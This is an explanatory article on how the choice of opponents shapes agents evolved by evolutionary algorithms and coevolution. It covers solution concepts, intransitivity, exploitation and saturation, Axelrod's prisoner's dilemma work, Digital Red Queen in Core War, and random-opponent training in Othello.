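# Fixed opponents and coevolutionary arms races: how the choice of opponents shapes evolved agents

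## What does it mean to evolve an agent against an opponent?

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, copies the better ones with slight changes, and repeats. Engineers use it when a good design is easier to recognise than to derive. Here the candidates are agents, meaning programs or robots that act in an environment, and the task is a contest, such as a chase, a board game, or a fight between two programs. An agent's score therefore depends on its opponent as well as on the agent itself.

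Most evolutionary algorithms use a fitness function that the designer writes in advance. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with coevolution, where an individual's fitness comes from its interactions with other individuals. The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* describes coevolution as an approach to problems for which nobody has a function that evaluates a solution directly. For example, an engineer can calculate the load limit of a bridge design, but can judge a chess player only by results against other players.

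### One generation

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), for example, compares four algorithms for evolving predator and prey robots. In the simplest, each side goes through the following steps in every generation.

1. Create variants. The algorithm takes one parent, a list of the connection weights in the robot's controller, and makes 40 copies with small random changes.
2. Play contests. Each copy plays 10 episodes, each against a different opponent.
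3. Score. A copy's fitness is its average result over the 10 episodes.
4. Select. From the 40 scores the algorithm estimates which direction of change in the weights raises fitness, and it moves the parent a small step that way.
5. Mutate. The algorithm perturbs the new parent to make the next 40 copies.

That is 400 contests per side per generation, and the loop continues until the robots have used 75 billion evaluation steps. A textbook algorithm selects more crudely. It discards the worst agents and lets the best reproduce, often using crossover (splicing two parents together) as well as mutation. Mutations can also come from a large language model instead of random noise, as in *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), where the model rewrote the code of competing programs.

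The loop runs the same way wherever the opponents in step 2 come from, but the agents it produces depend on that source. A little notation makes the reason clear.

### Fitness as an average over opponents

Write $g(a, b)$ for the result of agent $a$ against opponent $b$. It might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or something finer, such as the share of chases in which an evader escapes. The fitness of $a$ over a set of opponents $B$ is then

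$$F(a; B) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} g(a, b).$$

Take four invented evaders and three invented pursuers. Each entry gives the share of chases that the evader survives.

| Evader | Slow chaser | Fast chaser | Interceptor | Average of all three | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinter | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.0 |
| Dodger | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.3 |
| Hider | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
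| Plodder | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.2 |

If $B$ contains only the slow chaser, the Sprinter ranks first with a perfect score. If $B$ contains only the interceptor, the Sprinter ranks last and the Hider first. With all three pursuers in the set, the Dodger wins and the Sprinter drops to third. The evaders are identical in all three cases, so the rankings change only because of the choice of columns.

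Selection also depends on how many of each type of opponent the set contains, so a large set dominated by one type can have much the same effect as a smaller one. Suppose the set holds ten copies of the slow chaser, one fast chaser and one interceptor. The Sprinter then averages 0.87 and the Dodger 0.68, so selection favours the Sprinter almost as if the fast chaser and the interceptor were absent.

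When contests take a lot of computation, an agent meets only a sample of the opponents, and two members of the same population may meet different ones. A Sprinter that drew the slow chaser would score 1.0, and a Dodger that drew the interceptor would score 0.3. O'Reilly and colleagues therefore treat any ranking in a coevolving population as a noisy estimate. They also note that a designer can replace the average with the minimum, maximum or median result, which changes the winner again.

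### Where the opponents come from

Evolving an agent against one fixed opponent takes the least computation. Kumar and colleagues begin this way in Core War, a programming game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a virtual computer and try to crash one another. In the first round, their method evolves a new warrior to defeat a single given one. A fixed set uses several opponents that stay the same throughout training. With random opponents, the algorithm draws new strategies as training goes on, so the agent has no particular set to memorise, but the draws do not become stronger as the agent improves.

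In competitive coevolution, the opponents evolve too. When both players have the same role, as in most board games, one population is enough, because agents can play against others in their own generation. Two populations suit unequal roles, such as predator and prey or attacker and defender. Researchers often call the two sides "solutions" and "tests". These terms fit W. Daniel Hillis's sorting networks, which evolved against lists of numbers that were hard to sort. The populations can change at the same time or take turns. In one algorithm that O'Reilly and colleagues describe, new attackers face the previous generation's defenders, and new defenders then face the updated attackers. *PopuLoRA* (2026) applies the two-population scheme to language models, with teachers that pose problems and students that solve them.

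An archive of past champions, or hall of fame, adds memory. After each generation the algorithm stores a copy of the best agent, and later generations play against the stored copies. The robots described above drew their 10 opponents at random from such an archive. Kumar and colleagues instead put every earlier champion into the same battle. In round $t$ they look for the warrior

$$w_t = \arg\max_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Fitness}(w; \{w_0, \ldots, w_{t-1}\})\right],$$

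where the expectation runs over random seeds, since the starting positions in memory vary. They point out a side effect of a growing archive: each newcomer has less influence than the one before, so the fitness function changes less and less from round to round.

The number of contests required depends on how the designer pairs the players. The table below assumes $N$ agents in each evolving population, $k$ opponents per agent where the algorithm draws a sample, and one contest per pair. The last column uses $N = 40$ and $k = 10$.

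| Opponents | Contests per generation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed opponent | $N$ | 40 |
| Fixed set of $k$ | $kN$ | 400 |
| Random opponents, $k$ per agent | $kN$ | 400 |
| One coevolving population | $N/2$ (one-against-one) to $N(N-1)/2$ (all-against-all) | 20 to 780 |
| Two coevolving populations | $N$ (one-against-one) to $N^2$ (all-against-all) | 40 to 1,600 |
| Archive of $t$ champions | $kN$ (sample) or $tN$ (whole archive) | 400, or 4,000 at $t = 100$ |

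The lowest contest counts in the coevolving rows are small partly because one contest scores both players. But one-against-one pairing gives each agent a single result, so a lucky pairing can decide which agents reproduce. All-against-all pairing removes that luck, but the number of contests grows with the square of the population. Designers often choose something in between, such as a knockout tournament, which takes 39 contests for 40 agents. Some systems place the agents on a grid where they play only their neighbours.

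In reinforcement learning, self-play means that an agent improves through trial, error and reward against copies or past versions of itself. *MatrixWorld* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023) classifies this as a form of competitive coevolution. The learning rule usually differs from that of an evolutionary algorithm, but self-play also requires a choice of opponents. The fictitious self-play described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, draws uniformly from all earlier versions of the opponent, much as an evolutionary algorithm draws from an archive.

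### What "best" means

After the loop has run, someone has to decide which agent won, and researchers call the rule for deciding this a solution concept. The Encyclopedia of Machine Learning's *Solution Concept* (2010) defines it as a criterion for which points in the search space count as solutions, and advises designers to consider whether their algorithm implements the concept they intended. Four solution concepts come up repeatedly, and the table of evaders is enough to show how they differ.

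Highest expected utility picks the agent with the best average result against opponents drawn from a stated distribution. *A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* (2019) notes that if every opponent is equally likely, this is the plain average over all of them. The Dodger has the highest plain average, at 0.63. Best worst case picks the agent whose lowest score is highest, which is the Hider, at 0.4.

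A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each side such that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. For an evader $a^*$ and a pursuer $b^*$, where the pursuer wants the evader's score to be low, the condition is

$$g(a, b^*) \le g(a^*, b^*) \le g(a^*, b) \quad \text{for all } a, b.$$

The Hider and the interceptor satisfy this inequality. No other evader reaches 0.4 against the interceptor, and every other pursuer lets the Hider score more than 0.4. *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (2024) uses the same inequality in a simplified model of Hillis's problem, where designs and test cases are strings of zeros and ones. The hardest test is the string of all ones, and only the all-ones design passes it. That pair is both the best worst case and a Nash equilibrium.

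The Pareto-optimal set is based on treating each opponent as a separate objective. An agent is excluded only if another agent does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The Plodder is excluded because the Dodger does better in every column. The Sprinter, Dodger and Hider all remain, so three agents now count as "best", including one that the interceptor catches every time.

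Two experimenters can therefore run the same contests, disagree about which training method produced better agents, and each be right by their own standard. Much work on evolved robots uses expected utility. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) defends that choice on practical grounds, arguing that a Nash equilibrium does not necessarily perform well, and that the Pareto approach works only for deterministic problems and often involves too many objectives for a practical search.

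Those are good reasons when opponents are chosen without regard to the agent's weaknesses, but they are weaker when the opponent can study the agent before choosing its strategy. A pursuer that knows it faces the Dodger will play the interceptor every time, and the Dodger's 0.63 will fall to 0.3. Generality, the share of held-out opponents that an agent can beat or draw with, has the same limitation because it is also an average. An agent can score very well on it while losing every game to one particular opponent.

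The choice also affects the algorithm's design. Three archive methods in *A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* each guarantee steady improvement under a different concept: Nash Memory for Nash equilibrium, IPCA for the Pareto-optimal set, and MaxSolve for expected utility. Each guarantee holds only if the archive keeps receiving sufficiently diverse new candidates.

### Intransitivity

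The disagreements would be milder if contests always ranked agents in a single order. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a game transitive when A beating B and B beating C always means that A beats C. Players in such a game can be ranked, and an agent that beats the current champion also beats everyone the champion beats. Rock-paper-scissors is intransitive because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

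If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, each strategy averages zero against an even mix of the three. Against a population that is half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, paper averages +0.25, rock 0 and scissors −0.25, so selection favours paper. Once paper becomes common enough, scissors has the highest average. Each advantage depends on the current population, so no strategy has become better in a lasting sense.

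The solution concepts also differ here. Under the Pareto concept, the solution is all three strategies because none stands out, as the lecture slide *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates* puts it. The Nash equilibrium is a mixture that plays each strategy with probability one third. Any single strategy has a worst case of −1, while the mixture averages zero against every opponent. An algorithm that can output only one fixed strategy cannot represent this mixture.

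### Arms races and the Red Queen

The hope behind coevolution comes from biology. *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes how an adaptation in one lineage, such as predators, can change the selection pressure on another, such as their prey, and so produce a counter-adaptation. If each side keeps doing this to the other, the result may be runaway escalation. A lineage under strong selection may also out-evolve one under weak selection. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle, because a rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal.

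They did not expect escalation to continue forever, and listed four ways in which an arms race can end up:

- One lineage drives the other to extinction.
- One lineage reaches an optimum and thereby prevents the other from reaching its own.
- Both reach a mutual local optimum, as flowers and bees may have done.
- The race has no stable end and cycles continuously.

Extinction doesn't carry over directly to software, because an evolutionary algorithm normally refills each population to a set size. A hopelessly beaten population therefore survives and keeps losing. The other three outcomes in this list do carry over directly, but none of them is the open-ended improvement that an experimenter usually wants.

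The Red Queen hypothesis is a few years older and began with fossils. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen plotted how many members of a taxonomic group survive to a given age and found roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, writes the pattern as exponential decay,

$$N(t) = N_0 e^{-\lambda t},$$

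with a constant extinction rate $\lambda$. A lineage that had already lasted a long time was no safer than a new one. Van Valen's explanation was that each species' environment consists largely of other species, which are evolving too, so an improvement in one makes conditions worse for others. The name comes from the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place.

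Later writers loosened the idea. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) points out that the common version, in which fitness stays constant because the environment keeps changing, subtly misstates a claim that was originally about extinction. The fossil law is also in dispute. In *Taxonomic survivorship curves*, Van Valen conceded to early critics only that the threshold for rejecting poor data had been slightly too lenient. Solé finds a constant extinction rate consistent with the data for some well-preserved groups, but the science magazine Nautilus has reported a University of Zurich study of 20,000 fossils that refutes the law for sharks and rays. In a rival account, the Court Jester model, changes in the physical environment, such as climate, play the larger role over long periods.

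Experiments with evolved agents rely on the looser version, which follows from how coevolution calculates fitness, so they do not depend on how that dispute ends. If predators and prey improve at the same pace, the capture rate stays flat, as Sun and colleagues note in their discussion of Dawkins and Krebs, but it also stays flat if neither side improves.

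## Why can an agent that beats a fixed opponent still be weak?

When the opponent never changes, a rising score means the agents are getting better at beating that opponent. This avoids the Red Queen problem, in which both sides may be improving even though the capture rate stays flat. But the score doesn't measure how well the agents would do against anyone else, and a poor agent can score highly in two ways. The first is exploitation, where the agent wins by a trick that works on its training opponent and on few others. The second is saturation, where the whole population wins so often that scores no longer separate good agents from very good ones.

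### Exploitation

Suppose there are four opponents and training uses only the first. A specialist beats the first opponent every time and each of the others 10% of the time. A generalist beats each of the four 80% of the time. The specialist averages (100 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 32.5% across all four opponents, compared with the generalist's 80%. In training, though, the specialist scores 100% and the generalist 80%, so the specialist reproduces and the generalist may die out.

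The algorithm is working correctly when it produces such an agent. If $b_0$ is the training opponent, fitness is $g(a, b_0)$ and no other results count, so selection preserves general skill only to the extent that it helps against $b_0$. A mutation that gains one percentage point against $b_0$ and loses twenty against every other opponent counts as an improvement. A mutation that loses the twenty points and gains nothing is neutral, so it can spread by chance.

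Adding the other opponents to the training set helps only if they get enough weight, as with the ten slow chasers earlier. If a share $p$ of the contests is against the first opponent and the rest are split evenly among the other three, the specialist scores $p + 0.1(1 - p)$ and the generalist scores 0.8. The specialist scores higher when $p$ is above 7/9, or about 78%.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can also exploit a fixed opponent. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models on noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. In one set of runs the opponent was a fixed model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The trained model's win rate against it was 0% at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. Liu and colleagues interpret the rise as exploitation, but the win rate would also rise if the model were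 learning to play well. Their better evidence is that on other games and reasoning tests, scores improved at first and then levelled off when models trained against fixed opponents, while self-play gave larger gains.

A more direct check is to compare an agent's results against its training opponents with its results against held-out ones. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) did this for a capture-the-flag game, where one system with a fixed set of opponents won 78% of its games against familiar opponents and 34% against new ones.

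### Saturation

Even an opponent with no special weakness stops being useful once every agent beats it. Take two agents that win 99% and 99.9% of their games against the training opponent. The second loses a tenth as often, which could reflect a large difference in skill. If each plays 20 games, the first wins them all with probability $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ and the second with probability $0.999^{20} \approx 0.98$. About 80% of the time, both win every game, and selection between them is then random.

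An experimenter can respond by playing more games or by finding a harder opponent. The table compares these options, assuming the agents win 50% and 70% of their games against the harder opponent.

| Opponent | Win rates of the two agents | Games each | Better agent scores higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% and 99.9% | 20 | 18% | 80% |
| Original | 99% and 99.9% | 300 | 90% | 8% |
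| Harder | 50% and 70% | 20 | 88% | 5% |

Against the original opponent, it takes 15 times as many games to get about the same reliability. This is a strong practical reason to make opponents harder as agents improve, but a harder opponent won't always help. It may be hard in a way unrelated to the difference between these two agents. If it is so strong that both always lose, their scores tie at zero and are as useless for comparing them as two perfect scores. This is a form of disengagement, which also stalls coevolving populations.

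A finer score delays saturation. If fitness includes how quickly an agent won, or by how much, two undefeated agents can still have different scores. But selection may then favor faster and more lopsided wins over a weak opponent, which may have little to do with beating a strong one.

The two mechanisms often occur together, since a trick that never fails gives a perfect score and removes any pressure to learn something else. They can also occur separately. The language model that won 62.5% of its games against Gemini was far from saturation, and a population can saturate on a weak opponent through sound play.

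### Axelrod's eight opponents

An early example of exploitation comes from work on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors each score less than two cooperators. In the iterated version, the same players meet many times and can respond to each other's earlier moves.

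The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma around 1980. Tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move, won both. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, then asked what strategies would evolve against the same programs. Playing every candidate against the full field of more than 60 programs would have been slow, so he chose eight as representatives. Entries' scores against those eight accounted for 98% of the variance in their scores against the whole field. A candidate's fitness was a weighted average of its eight results, with weights chosen to match the full tournament as closely as possible.

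Each evolving strategy was a string of 70 letters, C for cooperate or D for defect. Of these, 64 gave the strategy's next move after each of the 4 × 4 × 4 possible outcomes of the previous three rounds. The other six supplied an imaginary history for the start of the game. There are $2^{70}$ such strings, or about $10^{21}$. Each run started from random strings and examined at most 1,000, with 20 strategies in each of 50 generations. Each strategy played a 151-move game against each representative. A strategy with an average score mated once, and one that scored a standard deviation above average mated twice.

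Across 40 runs, most populations ended up close to tit for tat. They scored about as well and made the same choice 95% of the time. In 11 runs, however, the median strategy did substantially better. Axelrod's threshold for this was 450 points, compared with tit for tat's 428.

The strategies in these 11 populations always defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, and used the opponent's reaction to work out which of the eight representatives they were facing. They exploited the one that could be exploited. With most of the others they "apologised" and settled into cooperation, though they lost some cooperation with two of them. No program in the original tournament had managed this combination. The strategies also broke what had looked like the main lesson of the tournaments, which was never to defect first.

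Axelrod wrote that it would not be accurate to call the new strategies better than tit for tat, and that they were "probably not very robust in other environments". He added that they would undermine themselves if the environment could respond. Exploited programs would do badly and become rarer, so the strategies that depended on them would lose their advantage. He based this caveat on how the strategies worked and did not present it as the result of a test against new opponents.

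A weak search can make a set of opponents look more robust than it is. In the other 29 runs, populations that had settled on reciprocity tended to stay there, because an opening defection lowers the score of a strategy that can't yet use the information it provides. Axelrod describes this as a local maximum. When he repeated the experiment with one parent per offspring instead of two, only 5 of 40 runs found the better strategies. An experimenter who had done just a few runs could easily have concluded that the eight representatives reward only cooperation.

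Even when a few representative opponents predict scores against the whole field, they may stop doing so once agents evolve against them. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recovered the original Fortran programs and rechecked a similar regression from Axelrod's 1980 report, which used five representatives. It still explained 95.7% of the variance in scores. But people wrote the programs in that regression without aiming at the representatives. When evolution selects for high scores against the representatives, a strategy can score well by exploiting one of them without being able to exploit the programs it stands for.

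### Larger fixed sets

Tit for tat's reputation depends partly on a fixed set of opponents. Knight and colleagues ran the second tournament 25,000 times, and tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. They also found that the opponents suited it unusually well. The programs cooperated on 75% of moves on average, and many entrants, knowing the first tournament's result, had designed programs to resemble tit for tat or cooperate with it.

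When Knight and colleagues expanded the field to 272 strategies, the best of the original entries came 16th. It was a more elaborate relative of tit for tat by Otto Borufsen, with ways to escape from mutual defection and to spot opponents that play at random. It also did better than tit for tat when a random 1% of moves in the original tournament were flipped. So a strategy that only matched tit for tat against the eight representatives had matched the winner of just one contest.

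The obvious remedy is to train against more opponents. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes strategies trained against more than 170 opponents using evolutionary and particle swarm algorithms.

This should help because, with many opponents, a trick that works on just one of them raises an agent's average score only if it loses almost nothing against the rest. Turning steady cooperation with one opponent into steady exploitation gains 2 points per move. With eight equally weighted opponents, the trick raises the average as long as it loses less than 2/7, or about 0.29 points per move, against each of the others. With 170 opponents, the limit falls to 2/169, or about 0.012.

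All the trained strategies won standard tournaments against the full collection of other opponents, but they had trained against that same collection, so these wins only measure performance on the training opponents. The 272-strategy tournament is a somewhat harder test because it added the programs from 1980, and trained strategies took 11 of the first 13 places. However, most of that field came from the same library as the training opponents. Knight and colleagues add that the winners seem to owe part of their success to exploiting weaker strategies. A large field makes a trick that works on only one opponent nearly useless, but a trick that works on thirty can still improve a strategy's result.

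The opponents also need to differ in useful ways. Epstein (1994) argued in *Toward an Ideal Trainer* that training should be broadly varied and include play at many levels, and found that variety introduced by random choice did not prepare agents reliably.

Axelrod tried a different remedy in ten further runs in the same 1987 work. He dropped the representatives and had each strategy play the other 19 in its population. Cooperation fell at first, because few players responded to it and defection is the best policy against an unresponsive player. After 10 or 20 generations the trend reversed. Strategies that returned cooperation did well with one another, lost little to defectors, and spread. No single program was permanently available to exploit, but the rising scores came from games within the population, so they don't measure how the survivors would do against outsiders.

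*Competitive Environments Evolve Better Solutions for Complex Tasks* (Angeline and Pollack, 1993) reported that fitness based on contests within the population can produce more robust solutions than a fixed fitness function. *Digital Red Queen* used both kinds of training in one environment, with several hundred human-written programs available for testing.

### Digital Red Queen: the set-up

Core War, the game that Kumar and colleagues used, pits programs called warriors against each other in a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The virtual machine executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. Because it doesn't distinguish code from data, a warrior can overwrite any cell, including its own. A process stops when it executes an instruction called DAT, so a warrior attacks by writing DATs into cells that its opponent is about to execute. Each warrior can start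 extra processes, up to a total of 8,000, and is out only when all of them have stopped. Some human-written warriors scatter DATs through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some scan for opponents before attacking.

A warrior could overfit here. For example, a bomber that writes a DAT into every tenth cell will always hit a twelve-instruction opponent, wherever that opponent starts. But a five-instruction opponent fits between the bombs from half of its possible starting positions. Training against the longer program alone would create no pressure to close the gaps.

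In each round, the method searches for one new warrior. It keeps a grid of warriors sorted by behaviour and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a warrior at random from the grid.
2. Give its code to a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and ask for changes that could improve it.
3. Run the new warrior in 20 simulated battles with random starting positions, and average the results.
4. Find the new warrior's cell in the grid from two measurements: how many processes it started and how much of the memory it used.
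5. Store it there if the cell is empty or if its fitness is higher than the occupant's.

The language model mutates the warriors. Its prompt includes a short manual for Redcode, the assembly language of Core War, but no results from earlier battles. Random edits would mostly produce programs that don't work, so the model's general knowledge of code makes the search far more efficient. Without evolution, a warrior written by the model beat only 1.7% of human warriors on average. Larger models gave no significant improvement in preliminary tests.

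The grid comes from an algorithm called MAP-Elites. A warrior competes for a place only with others that behave similarly, so a mediocre program with an unusual approach can survive and later become the parent of a good one. When Kumar and colleagues merged all the cells into one, the search performed significantly worse, especially in later rounds. But MAP-Elites diversifies the candidates, not the opponents, so it can find many ways to beat one program without ensuring that any of them work against another.

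Fitness rewards both surviving and eliminating others. A battle of $N$ warriors over $\mathcal{T}$ time steps distributes $N$ points in total. At each step the living warriors share $N/\mathcal{T}$ points equally:

$$\text{Fitness}(w_i) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{\mathcal{T}} \frac{N}{\mathcal{T}} \cdot \frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau},$$

where $A^i_\tau$ is 1 if warrior $i$ is alive at step $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Battles last up to 80,000 steps. If two warriors both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one kills the other at step 40,000, the winner gets 1.5 and the loser 0.5. A kill at step 1,000 is worth almost 1.99. Fast and slow wins therefore get different scores, which delays saturation, but no warrior can score above 2 in a two-player battle however good it is.

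### One round: many specialists

The first experiment used fixed opponents. For each of 294 human-written warriors, Kumar and colleagues ran one search of 1,000 iterations to find a warrior that would defeat it. The search used the human warrior only as a target, not as starting code.

| Warriors tested | Result against the human warriors |
|---|---|
| One written by the model, no evolution (average) | Beats 1.7% |
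| Best of eight written by the model | At least one beats 22.1% |
| All the evolved warriors together | At least one beats 89.1%; at least one beats or ties 96.3% |
| One evolved warrior (average) | Beats or ties 27.9% |

The figure of 96.3%, or 283 of the 294, means that for almost every human program, a large collection contains at least one warrior that can beat or tie it. A group of weak warriors can achieve this. If each of ten warriors beat or tied a random 27.9% of opponents, independently of the others, at least one would succeed against $1 - 0.721^{10}$, or about 96%, of them. Real results overlap much more, since some human programs lose to almost everything, but the calculation shows that a group can have high coverage even when each member is weak. The 27.9% is more relevant to anyone entering a single warrior in a tournament.

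Kumar and colleagues describe the individual warriors as brittle and probably overfit to their training opponents. They are right to say "probably", because a low score against the field could also mean that 1,000 iterations are too few to produce a good warrior of any kind. The clearest evidence of overfitting would come from comparing each warrior's result against its own target with its results against everyone else. The group figures don't allow that comparison, because the warrior that beat a given human program may not be the one that trained on it.

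### Many rounds: more general warriors

The second experiment ran for many rounds, with past champions as opponents. Kumar and colleagues varied how many recent champions each new warrior had to face, from only the latest to the last ten, and they treat the version with ten as the full method. They measured generality in one-against-one battles with 317 human-written warriors.

Average generality rose over the rounds for every history length, even when each warrior faced only the previous champion, so improvement did not require a long list of opponents. However, every search began with all the earlier champions in its grid, so old strategies could still be used as parents even when they were no longer opponents.

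One warrior that Kumar and colleagues picked out as an example beat 80% of the human programs and beat or tied 85%. This result isn't typical, but it shows that a program can become good at Core War in general without training on the test opponents. Across the full runs, warriors that started many processes tended to do best, which makes sense as a general strategy because an opponent has to stop every process to win. This pattern is only a rough guide because it averages fitness scores earned against different opponents.

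A longer history also reduced intransitivity. Kumar and colleagues counted the trios of champions in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and found 77% fewer when the history grew from one champion to ten. A new warrior that must face ten predecessors gains less from a strategy that beats the latest one but loses to an older one.

The independent runs also grew more alike in behaviour over the rounds, although they had started from different programs. Kumar and colleagues measured each warrior's behaviour by its fitness against every human opponent in the test set. The source code, however, stayed about as varied as it had been early on, according to a numerical comparison of the programs' text. The researchers compare this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately and by different routes.

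The convergence is weak and visible only in statistics over all 96 runs; some individual runs don't show it. If the fitted trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The profile also changed less per round as a run went on, but a growing archive would cause some of that slowing anyway.

The comparison with the first experiment also has limits. To save resources, the multi-round runs started from 96 human programs instead of 294. They still used far more computation, because each full run had 20 rounds (1,920 grids in total) and each round was a new search that built on the earlier ones. Later warriors therefore benefited from more search as well as more varied opponents.

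The opponents also did not evolve during a round. Kumar and colleagues present the method as a minimal version of earlier self-play techniques, in which old champions stay unchanged. Each round therefore trains a warrior against a fixed set of predecessors, and the warrior can still exploit weaknesses they happen to share. The new champion then joins the set and may lack those weaknesses.

A fixed-target search given as much computation as all 20 rounds combined would help separate the effect of new opponents from the effect of more search. The extra search may add little, because a warrior that already beats its only opponent quickly and reliably has almost no fitness left to gain.

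## What does training against random opponents hide?

Drawing new random opponents every generation is an obvious way to stop agents from exploiting a fixed opponent. Selection can then keep favouring a trick only if it works against a good share of all possible strategies. The opponents are also varied from the start, whereas a coevolving population may become close relatives that all play alike. And if the "best" agent is the one with the highest expected utility, results against a random sample of opponents estimate that utility directly.

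### The case for random opponents

Chong, Tiňo and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, worked out how large the sample needs to be. Let $G$ be an agent's true average result on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\hat{G}$ its average over $N$ random opponents. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution of results, gives

$$P(|\hat{G} - G| \ge \varepsilon) \le \frac{1}{4N\varepsilon^2}.$$

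About 385 opponents are enough to be 95% sure that the estimate is off by less than five percentage points. An average of many independent results is close to normally distributed, so the number needed is approximately $N = 1.96^2\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single result, which can't exceed 0.5 on this scale. Without the normal approximation, an experimenter would need 2,000 opponents. A sample of 385 is small enough to use the estimate as a fitness function.

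Chong and colleagues tried this on Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Each evolved player was a list of 64 weights, one per square, which give a board $b$ the value

$$f(b) = \sum_{i=1}^{64} w_i b_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white disc and 0 for an empty square. The player works out the value of the board after each of its legal moves. It picks the highest value if it is playing black and the lowest if it is playing white, and looks no further ahead. A random opponent follows the same rule with randomly drawn weights, so it is not a player that makes random moves.

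The table gives the average score of the final players over 30 runs. The test opponents were 50,000 new random players.

| Opponents in training | Score as black | Score as white |
|---|---|---|
| The population of 50 (coevolution) | 74.5% | 75.8% |
| 50 random players | 82.2% | 81.8% |
| 500 random players | 87.5% | 86.0% |
| 5,000 random players | 89.9% | 88.6% |
| 50,000 random players | 90.6% | 89.3% |

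The methods in the first two rows used the same number of games, and training against random opponents scored six to eight points higher. It did this well even though a sample of 50 is noisy. For an agent that wins 80% of its games, the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 points. Scores under coevolution also swung widely from one generation to the next. Chong and colleagues attribute this to populations that overspecialise in one strategy until another strategy exploits it and takes over. They also tried combining the two kinds of fitness and found that adding coevolving opponents only increased the fluctuation.

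All of these scores are against held-out opponents, so the agents hadn't memorised the test. But the test opponents came from the same distribution as the random training opponents, so random sampling, unlike coevolution, optimised exactly what the test measured.

Random sampling also won on an iterated prisoner's dilemma with three levels of cooperation, by 90.9% to 87.3% with 500 random opponents. That result is weaker evidence of skill, because a player scored a win whenever it earned more points than its opponent. Player A's lead changes on each move by $2.5(c_B - c_A)$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the two players' levels of cooperation, from −1 to 1. A player that always defects therefore never falls behind, and most of the evolved players came close to always defecting. Over 150 moves, a player that always defects beats tit for tat by 154 points to 149, while two cooperators would have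 earned 600 each.

### Two rankings of the same players

Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, repeated the Othello comparison and then made the evolved players play each other. They compared five methods that differed only in how they assigned fitness. Each method used the same 64 weights and kept 50 players. In every generation, the best 25 survived and each produced one mutant, with a small random change to every weight. Each run lasted 200 generations of 5,000 games, or one million games, and each method had 120 runs.

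In random sampling, each player met 50 random opponents, newly drawn every generation. In one-population coevolution, the 50 players met one another. In two-population coevolution, they met a second population of evolving opponents. An opponent got a fitness point for each pair of players that had different results against it, and shared the point with any other opponents that separated the same pair. In the remaining two methods, random players replaced half of the coevolving opponents.

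Jaśkowski and colleagues first tested the best player from the end of each run against random opponents, in 50,000 games. They then held a round-robin tournament between teams of 120 players, one team per method. Every player played every member of the other teams twice, once with each colour.

| Method | Average against random opponents | Rank | Tournament score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 86.46% ± 0.25 | 1 | 47.7% | 4 |
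| Two populations, mixed with random | 86.44% ± 0.26 | 2 | 51.3% | 2 |
| One population, mixed with random | 83.63% ± 0.37 | 3 | 54.9% | 1 |
| One population | 80.34% ± 0.54 | 4 | 50.0% | 3 |
| Two populations | 79.97% ± 0.58 | 5 | 46.2% | 5 |

The first column confirms what Chong and colleagues found. Random sampling scored about six points higher than both kinds of pure coevolution, although the two-population mixture matched it. In the tournament, however, its players lost to three of the other four teams, including the one-population mixture (56.3% to 43.7%) and even pure one-population coevolution (51.8% to 48.2%). Their only win was by 52% to 48% over two-population coevolution, and Jaśkowski and colleagues consider the overall difference between those two methods too small to draw conclusions from.

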